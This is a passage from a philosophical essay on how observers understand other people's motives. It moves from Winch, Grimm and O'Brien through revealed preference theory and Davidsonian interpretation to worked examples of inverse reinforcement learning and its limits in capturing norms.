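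Winch argued that a person might know the statistical probability of every word in Chinese without understanding Chinese or even knowing that it is a language. He concluded that Weber was wrong to use statistics to check an interpretation, and that only a better interpretation can correct a bad one. But his comparison shows only that knowing frequencies is not the same as knowing what people mean. Frequencies can still count against a claim about why someone acted. For example, an observer who understands promises might think Ana took her walk to keep one, then find that she breaks most of her other promises.

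Views differ on how far an observer must enter a way of life to understand the actions in it. Some ethnographers recommend immersion, and Winch thought it hard to learn one concept without learning many related ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates Taylor with a more modest view, that observers need not take part but must start from how participants themselves identify what they do. This seems to be enough, since an atheist can correctly report that people are praying. Critical theorists object that participants' ideas often conceal what really moves them, such as their economic position or motives they don't acknowledge. They may be right about the causes, but someone who claims that knights' prayers helped to keep the peasants obedient still has to know that they were prayers.

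### Grimm's proposal and two responses

An observer can know that a person is praying, and what for, without seeing why anyone would care about it. Grimm imagines a traveller from a remote part of the universe who studies a human being and learns how his beliefs, desires, loves and fears depend on one another. The traveller understands, in a sense, why the man acts in one way and not another. But the man might well complain that the traveller doesn't *really* understand him. Grimm thinks the traveller doesn't grasp what it is like to be the man, by which he means what it is like to have the man's cares and worries, more than how colours look or garlic smells to him.

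In 2016 Grimm defined this missing element more precisely, in an account that Morales-Carbonell (2021) examines in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*. Besides grasping how the parts of a person's mind depend on one another, we may want to recognize the person's aim as desirable or worth choosing. Grimm borrowed Anscombe's example of somebody who wants saucers of mud. An observer could simulate this person's thinking and predict where he will look for mud next, and still find the project baffling. Even so, Grimm (2016) argues in *Why Study History?* that the understanding history offers closely resembles the scientific kind.

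Morales-Carbonell doubts that taking an aim to be good is always a separate kind of understanding. "Desirable" has to mean something like "I could desire this", because if it meant only that someone could possibly desire the thing, everything would be desirable. We find out what we could desire much as we find out what other people could desire. To judge whether Sven could want chocolate, we may consider what he has eaten before, what his sister Sara likes, or an imagined scene in which he eats some. The imagined scene is informative only if we fill in the circumstances, such as that Sven lives where there is chocolate and doesn't associate it with stomach aches. Filling them in takes knowledge of what his desire depends on, which is the ordinary kind of understanding, so much of what Grimm treats as a separate kind is ordinary too.

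Morales-Carbonell allows one exception. When we imagine ourselves in someone's position, we may find that we actually want what they want, but the desire doesn't lead us to act because the beliefs that go with it are imaginary. He values this experience but doubts that understanding other people requires it.

This is persuasive about how we come to see an aim as desirable, but less persuasive about what seeing it that way consists in. Even if I learn from facts about Sven's circumstances that I would want chocolate in his place, it doesn't follow that seeing the appeal of chocolate is the same as knowing those facts.

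Stueber gives imagination a larger role than Abel, who claimed that empathy only supplies hunches. Whether it is reasonable for Peter to count leaves depends on what else he believes and values, and any of a vast number of things might be relevant. Stueber argues that we can pick out the relevant ones only by taking on Peter's thoughts in imagination and seeing which would matter to us in his situation. If Stueber is right, we also use empathy to judge whether a proposed motive would be a reason at all.

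Stueber accepts that we still need evidence to determine whether Peter acted for that reason. He expects that Peter would stop counting if told that scientists had already settled the question about moths. But he also claims that a person's beliefs and desires explain an action as reasons only if we can grasp them as reasons through empathy. If he is right, no one could act for a reason that nobody could imagine.

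### A motive that one cannot share

Repugnant acts are a test for these views, though some have ordinary motives. Grimm discusses the classicist Mary Beard's account of the slave market at Ephesus. Beard guesses that the Romans who went there thought of it as shopping, and that they wanted a gardener or a tutor for a child and worried about being cheated. We can see why somebody would want a tutor without accepting that it is permissible to buy one. Grimm argues that people who are quick to condemn often get such motives wrong, because they imagine malice where there was conformity or selfishness. He recommends asking what good the agents saw in what they were doing.

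But some people do act from malice. Suppose a man sends anonymous letters to a widow across the street because he enjoys watching her become afraid. A detective finds his diary and correctly infers this motive. She predicts that he will write more often when the widow keeps her curtains closed, since he then sees less of her fear, and that he will lose interest if the widow moves away. The detective knows what he wants and what would stop him, but she sees nothing worthwhile in frightening the widow.

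Following Grimm, she might look for something good that the man wants. Perhaps he has felt powerless all his life and the letters give him a sense of control, which she can see is worth wanting. If so, she has learned a good deal, including that a promotion at work might end the letters. Morales-Carbonell would point out that this also tells her what the man's desire depends on. But the explanation may be false, and Abel's warning is especially relevant here because people who want cruelty to make sense are tempted to invent an injury that explains it.

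If the man simply enjoys the widow's fear, that enjoyment is his reason for writing even if the detective cannot re-enact it. He picks his words for their effect on her and could say why he picked them. Stueber could reply that somebody else might be able to re-enact the enjoyment, but requiring only that *somebody* could imagine the motive rules out very little.

O'Brien gives a stricter account in *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding*. She argues that to understand an action as a rational response to a situation, we have to judge that it was justified or at least permissible, given what the agent believed. She imagines people who wonder why Al Gore conceded the 2000 American presidential election and learn that he feared causing political unrest. One of them would have fought on longer but understands the concession because he sees that the fear was a weighty reason. Another,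 who cannot see why unrest should matter more than keeping the other party out of office, may learn something about Gore's psychology but does not understand his action as a rational response.

On this account, a detective who thinks nothing could justify or permit the letters cannot understand them in this way, however much she knows about the man who wrote them. O'Brien accepts a similar result for someone who keeps watching television although he thinks he should be working. She says we may know what that is like, but we can't make the action fully intelligible as a rational response. Yet most of us can see the point of staying on the sofa, since it is more comfortable than working. So seeing the point of an action must require less than judging it permissible.

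Seeing the point of an action also seems to require less than finding its aim good. The detective may have felt the milder pleasure of making a rival nervous. If she recognizes a much worse form of that pleasure in the letters, and can say what the man enjoys about the widow's fear and what would spoil it for him, she sees what made writing them worthwhile to him, without having to find anything good in it. By contrast, an observer could establish that the mud collector wants saucers of mud, predict which ones he will take, and know what would make him stop, without having any idea what he gets out of them.

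## The argument that a motive is nothing beyond a pattern of behaviour

If having a motive is simply behaving, and being ready to behave, in a certain pattern, then an observer who has the whole pattern right has missed nothing. Causalists and Grimm both assume instead that Ana's motive is something more than her walks. A causalist worries that an observer may name the wrong cause of the walks, while Grimm worries that someone who knows the causes may still not see what she gets out of walking. Ryle came close to equating motives with patterns of behaviour when he compared vanity to brittleness. Economists have developed a version of this view for preferences, and philosophers of mind have developed another for beliefs and desires.

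### Samuelson's test of consistency

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, which represents how much people want things. Economists of the time doubted anyone could measure it. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) writes that Samuelson hoped to derive the same conclusions about what people buy from restrictions on their observable choices alone.

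Economists now call his basic restriction the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone picks one option when she could have had another, she must never pick the second when she could have had the first. Suppose coffee costs €2 and a bun €1, and Ana spends €10 in a week on four coffees and two buns. Two coffees and six buns would also have cost €10, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket over the second. A month later she buys the second basket. If coffee has gone up to €4, her choices are consistent, because she spent €14 and the first basket would have cost €18. But if coffee has fallen to €1 and buns have risen to €2, she has broken the rule, because she paid €14 for the second basket when she could have had the first for €8.

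The weak axiom compares options two at a time. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to longer chains, so that someone who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C must not choose C when she could have A. He showed that anyone who passes this stricter test buys as if she were maximizing some utility function. Sydney Afriat later showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases, and economists use these functions to predict new choices.

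An economist can do all this while thinking of choices as evidence of something in the shopper's mind. The more controversial claim is that "Ana prefers the farther café" *means* only that she does, or would, choose it over the near one. If only her actual choices count, she has the same preference in all five stories about her, but if hypothetical choices count too, her preferences differ, because what would bring her into the near café changes from story to story. This second version is much more plausible, but it means that an observer who watches her for ten mornings sees only a small part of the pattern.

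### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent from the choices alone. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote his example of a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. She takes nothing out of politeness, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. If x is taking nothing and y and z are the apples, she picks x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. There is nothing odd about her behaviour, but it breaks the weak axiom because x and y were available both times.

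In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. He doesn't want cocaine in either case, but he would have learned something about his host from the offer.

Bossert and Suzumura think economists can account for the guest's choice about the apple by writing the norm into the theory. They list the choices the norm forbids, here taking y from {x, y}, and require only that the guest's pick be at least as good, by her own ranking, as everything the norm permits. The guest passes this test because the norm left her only x. But they place almost no limits on what the list may contain. If it forbade every option a person had turned down, any set of choices would pass. The economist therefore needs an independent reason to think the guest is following this norm.

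Watching many more dinners might supply part of that reason. An observer could find that the guest's choices depend on how many apples there are and not on the colour of the basket. He could then predict well when she would leave an apple, even if he had never heard of manners, but he would not know that she leaves it for somebody else.

### What the chooser believes

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, mainly because a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. If Ana wrongly thinks the near café is shut, her walk to the farther one doesn't show which she likes better. Beck repeats the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably mispredict what he eats at his next meal.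 Hausman also points to games in which a player's opponent moves last. The player may strongly prefer one of two endings and plan her own move accordingly, even though only her opponent gets to choose between them.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends revealed preference against the objection about belief (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020). She accepts that economists must take some account of people's minds, but only when they describe the options. On this approach, Ana chose between the farther café and what she took to be a locked door, and Sam chose what looked like avocado. The descriptions must fit what the person believes about her options and include any feature she perceives that would change her choice. Her preference can then still be nothing more than her choice between the options described this way.

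Beck objects that the second condition reintroduces motives under another name. If the presence of a former colleague changes what Ana chooses, Beck argues, that is because she cares about it, so an economist who works out which features to include is working out what motivates her. This seems too quick, because an observer can learn *that* a feature makes a difference without learning why, as the kiosk keeper did with the green van. Hausman's point about belief is harder to answer, because Thoma's observer needs to know what Ana thinks about the near café and cannot learn this from her walks alone.

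Thoma's account of explanation also gives little support to the view that a motive is only a pattern of behaviour. In an example from *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021), a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to treat coffee on a quiet day and coffee before a meeting as different options, and make similar distinctions for every other circumstance that would sway her. Thoma doubts that people usually have such detailed attitudes. A simple wish to stay calm explains why the woman chose tea. Thoma therefore treats preferences as summaries of choices, from which an observer may infer such wishes. The summaries can cover rats, pigeons and people acting from habit, whatever goes on inside them.

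On this account, a preference is a pattern of behaviour, while a motive is a state of mind. Many revealed preference theorists don't need to claim more than this. As Beck remarks, an economist of this school can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean what anyone else would.

If a preference is just a pattern of choices, it cannot also cause them, and "she chose the vegetarian dish because she prefers it" comes close to "she chose it because she chose it". Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation need not cite a cause and can instead unify many separate choices under one description. This is valuable if the choices had looked unrelated. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, take the stronger view that preferences are real phenomena that we cannot observe directly, like electrons.

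Beck shows what difference this makes. Suppose economists observe Thoma's coffee drinker only on days when she has no meeting. "She ranks coffee above tea" correctly sums up everything they have seen, but it is false as a claim about what produces her choices, because it leaves out whatever in her responds to a meeting. The economists could predict her choice on the next day without a meeting, but they would not know its cause, and they could not tell from the ranking alone what she finds worth having in either drink.

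### The radical interpreter

Interpretationists make a bolder claim about the mind, one that revealed preference theorists can avoid. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing* that, for interpretationists, to have beliefs and desires is to speak and act in ways that an interpreter can make sense of as rational, given those beliefs and desires.

Davidson developed this argument by imagining a "radical interpreter", who arrives among strangers knowing nothing about their language or opinions. Suppose she sees a man look at the sky, say a short sentence and pick up his coat. She could conclude that he expects rain if she knew that the sentence meant "It's going to rain", and she could guess what the sentence means if she knew that he expects rain, but she knows neither. His picking up the coat suggests that he expects rain only if she assumes that he wants to stay dry. For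 all she knows, he wants to get wet and believes that carrying a coat brings on a downpour. She has to work out his belief, his desire and his meaning together, as one solves equations with several unknowns.

Davidson thought the interpreter could do this only by assuming that the man is largely rational and that most of his beliefs are true. He called this the principle of charity. She then looks for the interpretation that makes the best sense of everything he says and does. The idea that the man wants to get wet becomes less plausible when he runs for a tree, and even less plausible when he says the same sentence to a child while buttoning up her jacket. The interpreter can still decide that Ana is wrong to think the near café is shut, but only because she takes Ana to be right about most other things, such as what a café is and where this one stands.

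According to Glock's *Reasons for Action* (2014), Davidson held that there is no other way to make sense of anyone's mental states, and that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn about them.

It is not obvious how this fits with Davidson's argument that a reason explains an action only if it caused that action. An interpreter might rightly say that Ana both likes the coffee and wants to avoid her colleague, but for Davidson, which desire she acted on depends on which one caused her walk this morning. So even he did not think that a motive, in the sense of what actually moved someone, is nothing beyond a pattern of behaviour. A stricter interpretationist would say that Ana acted on whichever desire the best interpretation picks out, which is close to von Wright's later view.

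David Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974 with a different version of the problem. In Lewis's version, which Chalmers (2025) quotes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, we begin with all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, whereas Lewis's can also look at Karl's brain. If two people would behave alike in every possible situation but differed inside, only Lewis's interpreter could tell them apart. Chalmers reports that philosophers have gradually moved from programmes based only on behaviour to ones like Lewis's, and he proposes a counterpart for AI systems that draws on their internal computations.

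Daniel Dennett stayed closer to behaviour. His method, the intentional stance, is to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. In his view, anything whose behaviour we can predict well this way really is a believer. The kiosk keeper doesn't take this stance towards Ana, since he relies on a van to predict what she will do. An observer who credits her with a wish to avoid her colleague can also predict what she will do when the firm buys a red van, or when she meets the colleague at the dentist's.

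### A thermostat and a table of replies

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees. We could predict its behaviour perfectly by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. Does it therefore have a belief and a desire?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use William Child's distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism to deal with cases like the thermostat. Pure interpretationists hold that something has certain beliefs if we can suitably interpret it as having them. Supplemented interpretationists hold that this is enough only if further conditions are met. A pure interpretationist may have to accept that a thermostat has beliefs about the room. Dennett, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read him, avoids this by adding that talk of beliefs and desires must explain a thing better than treating it as a physical system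 or an artefact does. The thermostat fails this test. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch, and from this we can also predict what will happen if somebody holds a match to the strip.

Davidson's view rules out the thermostat for another reason, since he thought only creatures with language have beliefs. Glock points out that this excludes animals too, so on this view a dog waiting by the door at six o'clock does not expect anyone. A revealed preference theorist, by contrast, can grant the thermostat a "preference" for 20 degrees without saying anything about its mind, but then we learn equally little about people's minds when she attributes preferences to them.

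The philosopher Ned Block imagined a much harder case in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour, and store them all in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person types again, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. The machine could converse as well as the programmers could, although it only looks up replies. Block concluded that it has no more intelligence than a toaster.

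Suppose the programmers wrote the machine's half of each conversation as Ana would have spoken it. If someone asks about the near café, the machine prints that an old colleague has breakfast there. If someone types that the colleague has moved to another city, it prints that the near café might then be worth a try. An interpreter who saw only these replies would infer a wish to avoid the colleague, and a pure interpretationist would have to agree that the machine has one. Davidson's requirement of language does not obviously exclude the machine. Whether Dennett's condition excludes it depends on what makes one explanation better than another. The table explains exactly how each reply comes about, but nobody could search it by hand, so an observer would predict the replies far more easily by pretending that the machine was Ana.

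Interpretationists can object that such a machine is impossible, since the table would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. Anything that talks sensibly for an hour must therefore produce its replies in some other way. That is a good reason to infer a mind from conversation in real life. But the objection treats conversation as evidence of what goes on inside the speaker, and interpretationism was meant to be an account of what having a belief or desire *is*, which has to cover imaginary cases as well.

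Defenders of the argument could instead require that the replies not come from a lookup table. Lewis's interpreter could check this by opening the machine. But whether something has a motive would then depend partly on how its behaviour is produced, so someone who inferred the motive from behaviour alone, however carefully, could have missed something.

Child also distinguishes the claim that being interpretable *constitutes* having beliefs from the weaker claim that the two always go together. The weaker claim is compatible with beliefs being inner states that always show up in the pattern of behaviour. The conclusion that there is no hidden cause to miss requires the stronger claim, which Block's machine threatens most directly.

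The example of the machine also shows how the three kinds of understanding differ. The interpreter can predict the machine's replies, and she has part of causal understanding because she knows that news of the colleague's move would change them, but she is wrong about what produces them. She would also seem to see the point of avoiding the near café, though if Block is right, there is nobody for whom avoiding it has a point.

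With a real person, interpretation shows the point of an action better than a preference ranking does, because the interpreter has to look for something that makes the action reasonable from the agent's point of view. But charity does not guarantee that she will find it. She could make sense of everything the mud collector says and does in light of his desire for saucers of mud and still have no idea what he sees in them.

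### When two interpretations fit equally well

Davidson accepted that incompatible interpretations of the same people can be equally correct. In Glock's example, one interpreter takes a stranger's sentences to be about objects, and another takes them to be about the objects' centres of gravity. Davidson compared such differences to those between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which use different numbers for the same temperature.

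Rival motives do not usually differ in this harmless way. Her colleague's departure will probably change Ana's route if she walks on only to avoid him, but not if she walks on only for the coffee. Her behaviour on ten mornings may fit both accounts, but only because ten mornings provide too little evidence to decide between them. An interpretationist who counts everything Ana *would* do and say can agree that one account is true and the other false. Similarly, if Nelson at Trafalgar thought he was out for a stroll in the park, he would have said so to anyone who asked, so there was a fact about his reason even if no trace of it survives. Interpretationists can therefore accept less indeterminacy than D'Oro's anti-causalist does.

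The difficult cases are those where two interpretations agree about everything the person would ever do or say. Suppose Ana would go to the farther café for the coffee alone, and would also go just to avoid her colleague. When her flatmate asks which it was on Tuesday, she says, "Both, I suppose." An interpretationist would say there is no further fact about which motive she acted on. This is quite believable, since people who have left a job often cannot say how much they left for the money and how much from boredom, and it is not clear that an exact answer exists.

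Davidson's poisoner, who wanted both to spare the other man pain and to be rid of him, is a harder case for the view. Suppose that either wish would have been enough, and that he would behave and talk the same way whichever one led him to act. It still seems possible that only one of them did. If so, the difference lies in what happened inside him, and an interpreter who has only behaviour cannot find it. Chalmers observes that theories often leave much undetermined when they define what a mental state is about by how the agent uses it, so philosophers increasingly also consider what the state responds to. Mathematical proofs also show that records of choices fit more than one motive in far more ordinary cases than this one.

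So a person's motives are sometimes indeterminate. When Ana says "both", her behaviour doesn't favour one answer, and there may be nothing else in her that does. But if something in the poisoner's brain would show that the wish to be rid of the man played no part, it is a mistake to call his motive indeterminate because his behaviour fits both motives.

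## How inverse reinforcement learning computes preferences from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use a person's actions to compute what they want. This is easier than the task of Davidson's radical interpreter, who has to work out what a stranger believes, wants and means all at once. In inverse reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the situations a person can be in, the options open to them and the likely results of each option, and usually assumes that the person knows those results too, so only the person's wants have to be inferred.

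### The decision process and its inverse

These methods describe a person's circumstances as a Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains the parts of this process for both economists and computer scientists. A state is a situation, such as standing at the corner by the near café. An action is any option the programmer lists for that state, whether or not a philosopher would count it as intentional. A transition probability is the chance that an action in one state leads to another state. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there.

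A reward function gives each state and action a number for how much the person wants it. A discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. At 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if it is two. A policy is a rule for what the person does in every state.

The value of an action, usually written Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever is likely to follow. Suppose that walking on gives Ana an immediate reward of −1 and, one step later, a coffee worth 10 to her. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking on has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If the near café's coffee is worth 7 to her and is also one step away, going in has a value of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so she should walk on.

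In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer writes down the reward function and a program finds a good policy by trial and error. Any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy is called a planner. Writing the reward function by hand works well for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg.

In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed the inverse of the reinforcement learning problem, which is to find the reward function an agent is optimizing. In the restatement by Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the inputs are measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first methods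 for solving the problem. They hoped to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to discover what people and animals are optimizing.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal. In every state, then, the action the agent takes must lead to at least as much value as any other action would. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition for the case where rewards depend only on the state. If a₁ is the action the agent takes in state s, then for every other action a,

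Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where P is the chance of arriving in state s′ and V is the value of being there. Once we know the policy, each value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The conditions are therefore linear inequalities, and a computer can search through them with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution that satisfies a list of such inequalities.

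Far too many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. If every reward is zero, for instance, all behaviour is optimal, including Ana's. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. They also had a version for behaviour that we have seen only in part. It scores situations by a few features, such as the length of a walk, and looks for the weight of each feature.

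Suppose Ana goes to the farther of two cafés every morning, and the programmer limits rewards to between −10 and 10. Leaving aside discounting and the effort of walking, a method that maximises how much the reward for her choice exceeds the reward for the alternative assigns 10 to the farther café and −10 to the nearer one. The gap of 20 comes entirely from the programmer's limits, since Ana's behaviour determines only which café ranks higher.

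On the tenth morning, she goes to the near café. If all ten choices were optimal, the two cafés must be equally good, and the program would reach the same conclusion if she had gone to each five times. To learn anything from the nine-to-one split, it has to allow for people not always choosing their best option.

### Ziebart's maximum-entropy method

Noisy rationality is the assumption that people choose better options more often, but not always. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built it into a formula for whole sequences of choices, such as a driver's route across a city. They described each route by a list of features f, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and gave each feature a weight θ. A route's reward is its features multiplied by their weights and added up, written θ·f. Its probability is

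P(route) = e^(θ·f) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of e^(θ·f) over all possible routes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two routes with the same reward are equally likely, and a route with one more unit of reward is about 2.72 times as likely.

The formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Ziebart and colleagues required the average features of the model's routes to match those of real drivers' routes. If real drivers averaged six left turns per trip, the model's routes had to as well. Many sets of probabilities meet this requirement, and they chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. Suppose we know only that Ana skips the near café for one of two farther ones on nine mornings in ten. The method gives each farther café a probability of 45%, because we have no reason to favour either.

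They tested this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. The model learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, its prediction covered 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. It predicted at least 90% of the route correctly on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. The improvement is modest because knowing a taxi's destination and assuming its driver wants to get there quickly is already enough to predict most of the route.

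Ziebart and colleagues expressed the learned weights in seconds. For example, each extra stretch of road deterred drivers as much as a 1.4-second delay, on top of the time it took to drive. The researchers assumed that drivers were trading off time, safety, stress and fuel, but the model included only types of road and turn. If it gave sharp left turns a large penalty, we could predict that drivers avoid them, but we wouldn't know whether drivers find them dangerous or tiresome.

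### A probability for every reward function

Both methods produce a single reward function, but Ramachandran and Amir had argued that there is usually too little information to settle on one. In their example, an agent keeps returning to one state. Its usual action there keeps it in place 40% of the time and sends it to each of two other states 30% of the time. The agent may like the state it returns to, or it may be gambling on reaching either of the others.

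They therefore begin with a prior, a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and update it with Bayes' rule. The update needs to know how likely an action is under a given reward function, for which they use a form of noisy rationality that applies to one choice at a time. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(αQ), where α measures how consistently the agent picks the better option. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it chooses the best option almost every time. After a series of choices,

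P(reward function | choices) ∝ e^(α × sum of the Q-values of those choices) × P(reward function).

The prior lets us include what we already know about the agent. For a treasure-hunting game, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards, because once the player has the treasure, it hardly matters whether the door is locked. They also showed that Ng and Russell's method is a special case, which returns the most probable reward function if we assume that the agent always acts optimally and expect most rewards to be close to zero. In tests on simulated agents, their Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's did.

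Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that applying noisy rationality to each choice separately can give equally good routes different probabilities. If three routes across town are equally good and two of them share their first street, a driver at the first junction is as likely to take the shared street as the other one. The route that stands alone therefore gets 50%, and the other two get 25% each. Their method compares whole routes and gives each a third. The two methods agree for Ana, who makes one choice between two cafés.

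### The same formula in economics

Economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their models, people always take the best option, but which option is best depends partly on things the observer can't see. Ana might have a sore foot or be short of time. If these hidden influences follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, each choice has exactly the same probability as under noisy rationality. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with suitable units, this model and the maximum-entropy one give the same probabilities for every choice, so no one could tell them apart from a record of situations and choices.

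Yet they explain differently why Ana uses the near café one morning in ten. On the economist's account, something was different that morning and she responded to it sensibly. In the later maximum-entropy models that Kang discusses, she gets some reward simply from varying her choices. Rawat and Rust doubt that anyone cares about varying their choices, and they read Ramachandran and Amir's version as treating a choice like Ana's as a mistake.

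If Ana is avoiding her former colleague, the economist is right, because she goes to the near café on the one morning in ten when the green van has taken him away. But the standard economic model also assumes that the hidden influences on one day are independent of those on the next, and his trips happen every fortnight. So all of these models would give the near café a 10% chance every morning, even though the kiosk keeper can predict which morning she will go there.

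### Nine mornings in ten

The formula for a single choice makes Ana's case easy to calculate. Under noisy rationality, the logarithm of the odds between two options equals the difference in their values multiplied by the consistency parameter α. Ana's odds are nine to one, so

α × (value of far café − value of near café) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

If α is 1, the farther café has a net advantage of 2.20. If α is 2, the advantage is only 1.10. A woman who cares a great deal but chooses erratically would therefore leave the same record as one who cares half as much but chooses more consistently. Mathematicians have studied the general form of this problem. Ten mornings are also a very small sample. Someone who went to the farther café 70% of the time in the long run would still go exactly nine times in ten mornings about one time in eight, and her net advantage would be 0.85 if α is 1.

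An observer can measure the strength of a preference in money. Suppose the near café cuts its price by €1, and over many mornings the share of Ana's visits that go to the farther one falls from 90% to 75%. This halves the log-odds, from 2.20 to 1.10, so €1 offsets half of the farther café's advantage and €2 would offset all of it. Ana would therefore pay up to €2 more to go to the farther café, but we still don't know what she values about it.

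Suppose an observer thinks Ana goes to the farther café either for better coffee or to avoid her colleague. Let α be 1, and let the extra walk have a value of −1 for her. If the better coffee is worth 3.20 to her on the first hypothesis, and avoiding her colleague is worth 3.20 on the second, the farther café has a net advantage of 2.20 on both. If the observer also assumes that the colleague was in the near café every morning, both hypotheses give Ana's record the same probability. An observer who considered them equally likely at the start still does after ten mornings, and would after a thousand.

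One morning, both Ana and the observer know that the colleague is away. If she goes to the farther café for the coffee, the chance that she walks on is still 90%. If she goes there to avoid the colleague, only the effort of the walk now matters, and the chance falls to 27%. If she stops at the near café, the probability that she was avoiding him rises from 50% to 88%. If she walks on, the probability that she goes for the coffee rises from 50% to 77%. The 77% depends on the observer's list of possible motives, which omits others that would also have kept her walking, such as a promise to the farther café's owner.

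### What the numbers are good for

Rawat and Rust quote Ng and Russell's remark that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than the policy. A reward function can also guide behaviour in circumstances that nobody has observed. Justin Fu and colleagues trained two programs to make a simulated four-legged "ant" walk as a demonstrator did, and then disabled two of the ant's legs. The program that had learned to imitate the demonstrator failed completely, but the one that had recovered a reward function could use it to learn a new way of crawling.

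Rawat and Rust report similar successes with people. Engineers at Google inferred what travellers want in a route from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16–24%. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated an economic model from the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment changed the treated group's behaviour. Such a prediction is stronger evidence of predictive understanding than a good fit to old data, but it can still fail when circumstances change. For example, a driving program that has confused what drivers want with how city traffic behaves may do badly in the countryside.

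The numbers are less informative about causes. If Ana walked to the farther café purely from habit, the method would still infer an advantage of 2.20, although she wasn't weighing anything. It would infer the same advantage if she wrongly believed the near café was shut, unless the programmer included her beliefs in the model. Economists sometimes assume what people want and infer their beliefs instead. Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and used where they aimed their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. But Davidson's problem remains, because choices alone are seldom enough to infer both wants and beliefs.

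Anything the output conveys about the point of Ana's walk comes from the labels. "Missing her colleague: 3.20" makes sense to a reader who has crossed a road to avoid somebody. If the programmer renamed the feature x₇, every calculation and prediction would stay the same, but no reader would see from the output why Ana walks on.

### Norms and the limits of a reward

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, object to Russell's proposal that machines could learn ethical behaviour by inferring people's rewards. They argue that when we judge what someone did, we consider intentions, reasons, norms and what the person would have done otherwise, all of which a record of preferences leaves out. A man in a queue can explain himself by saying that he wants a ticket or that this is how queues work. Two people may also follow the same norm in different ways, as when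 one calls a nurse for a patient in pain and the other holds the patient's hand. A program that had seen the right behaviour in every situation might, in their words, "know what to do, but not why to do it".

They also prove that some norms fit no reward function. Their example is an artificial case with three states, but a change to Ana's story gives it the same structure. Suppose she has promised both café owners to alternate between them. Every morning she stands at the same corner, in the same state. In a Markov decision process, some policy that always does the same thing in the same state does at least as well as any other, whatever the rewards. Under such a policy, Ana goes to the same café every day and so breaks her promise every other day. If the reward function made the cafés exactly equal, alternating would be optimal, but so would tossing a coin or never visiting one of them.

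A simple reward function can make alternating the best policy if each state records both where the person is and whether they went to the near café or the far one yesterday. But Arnold and colleagues point out that to cover every conceivable norm, a state would have to include the person's whole history, so no state would ever recur and the program could not generalize from one to another. To cover only the norms that matter, somebody has to decide which parts of the past to record, and inverse reinforcement learning doesn't make that decision.

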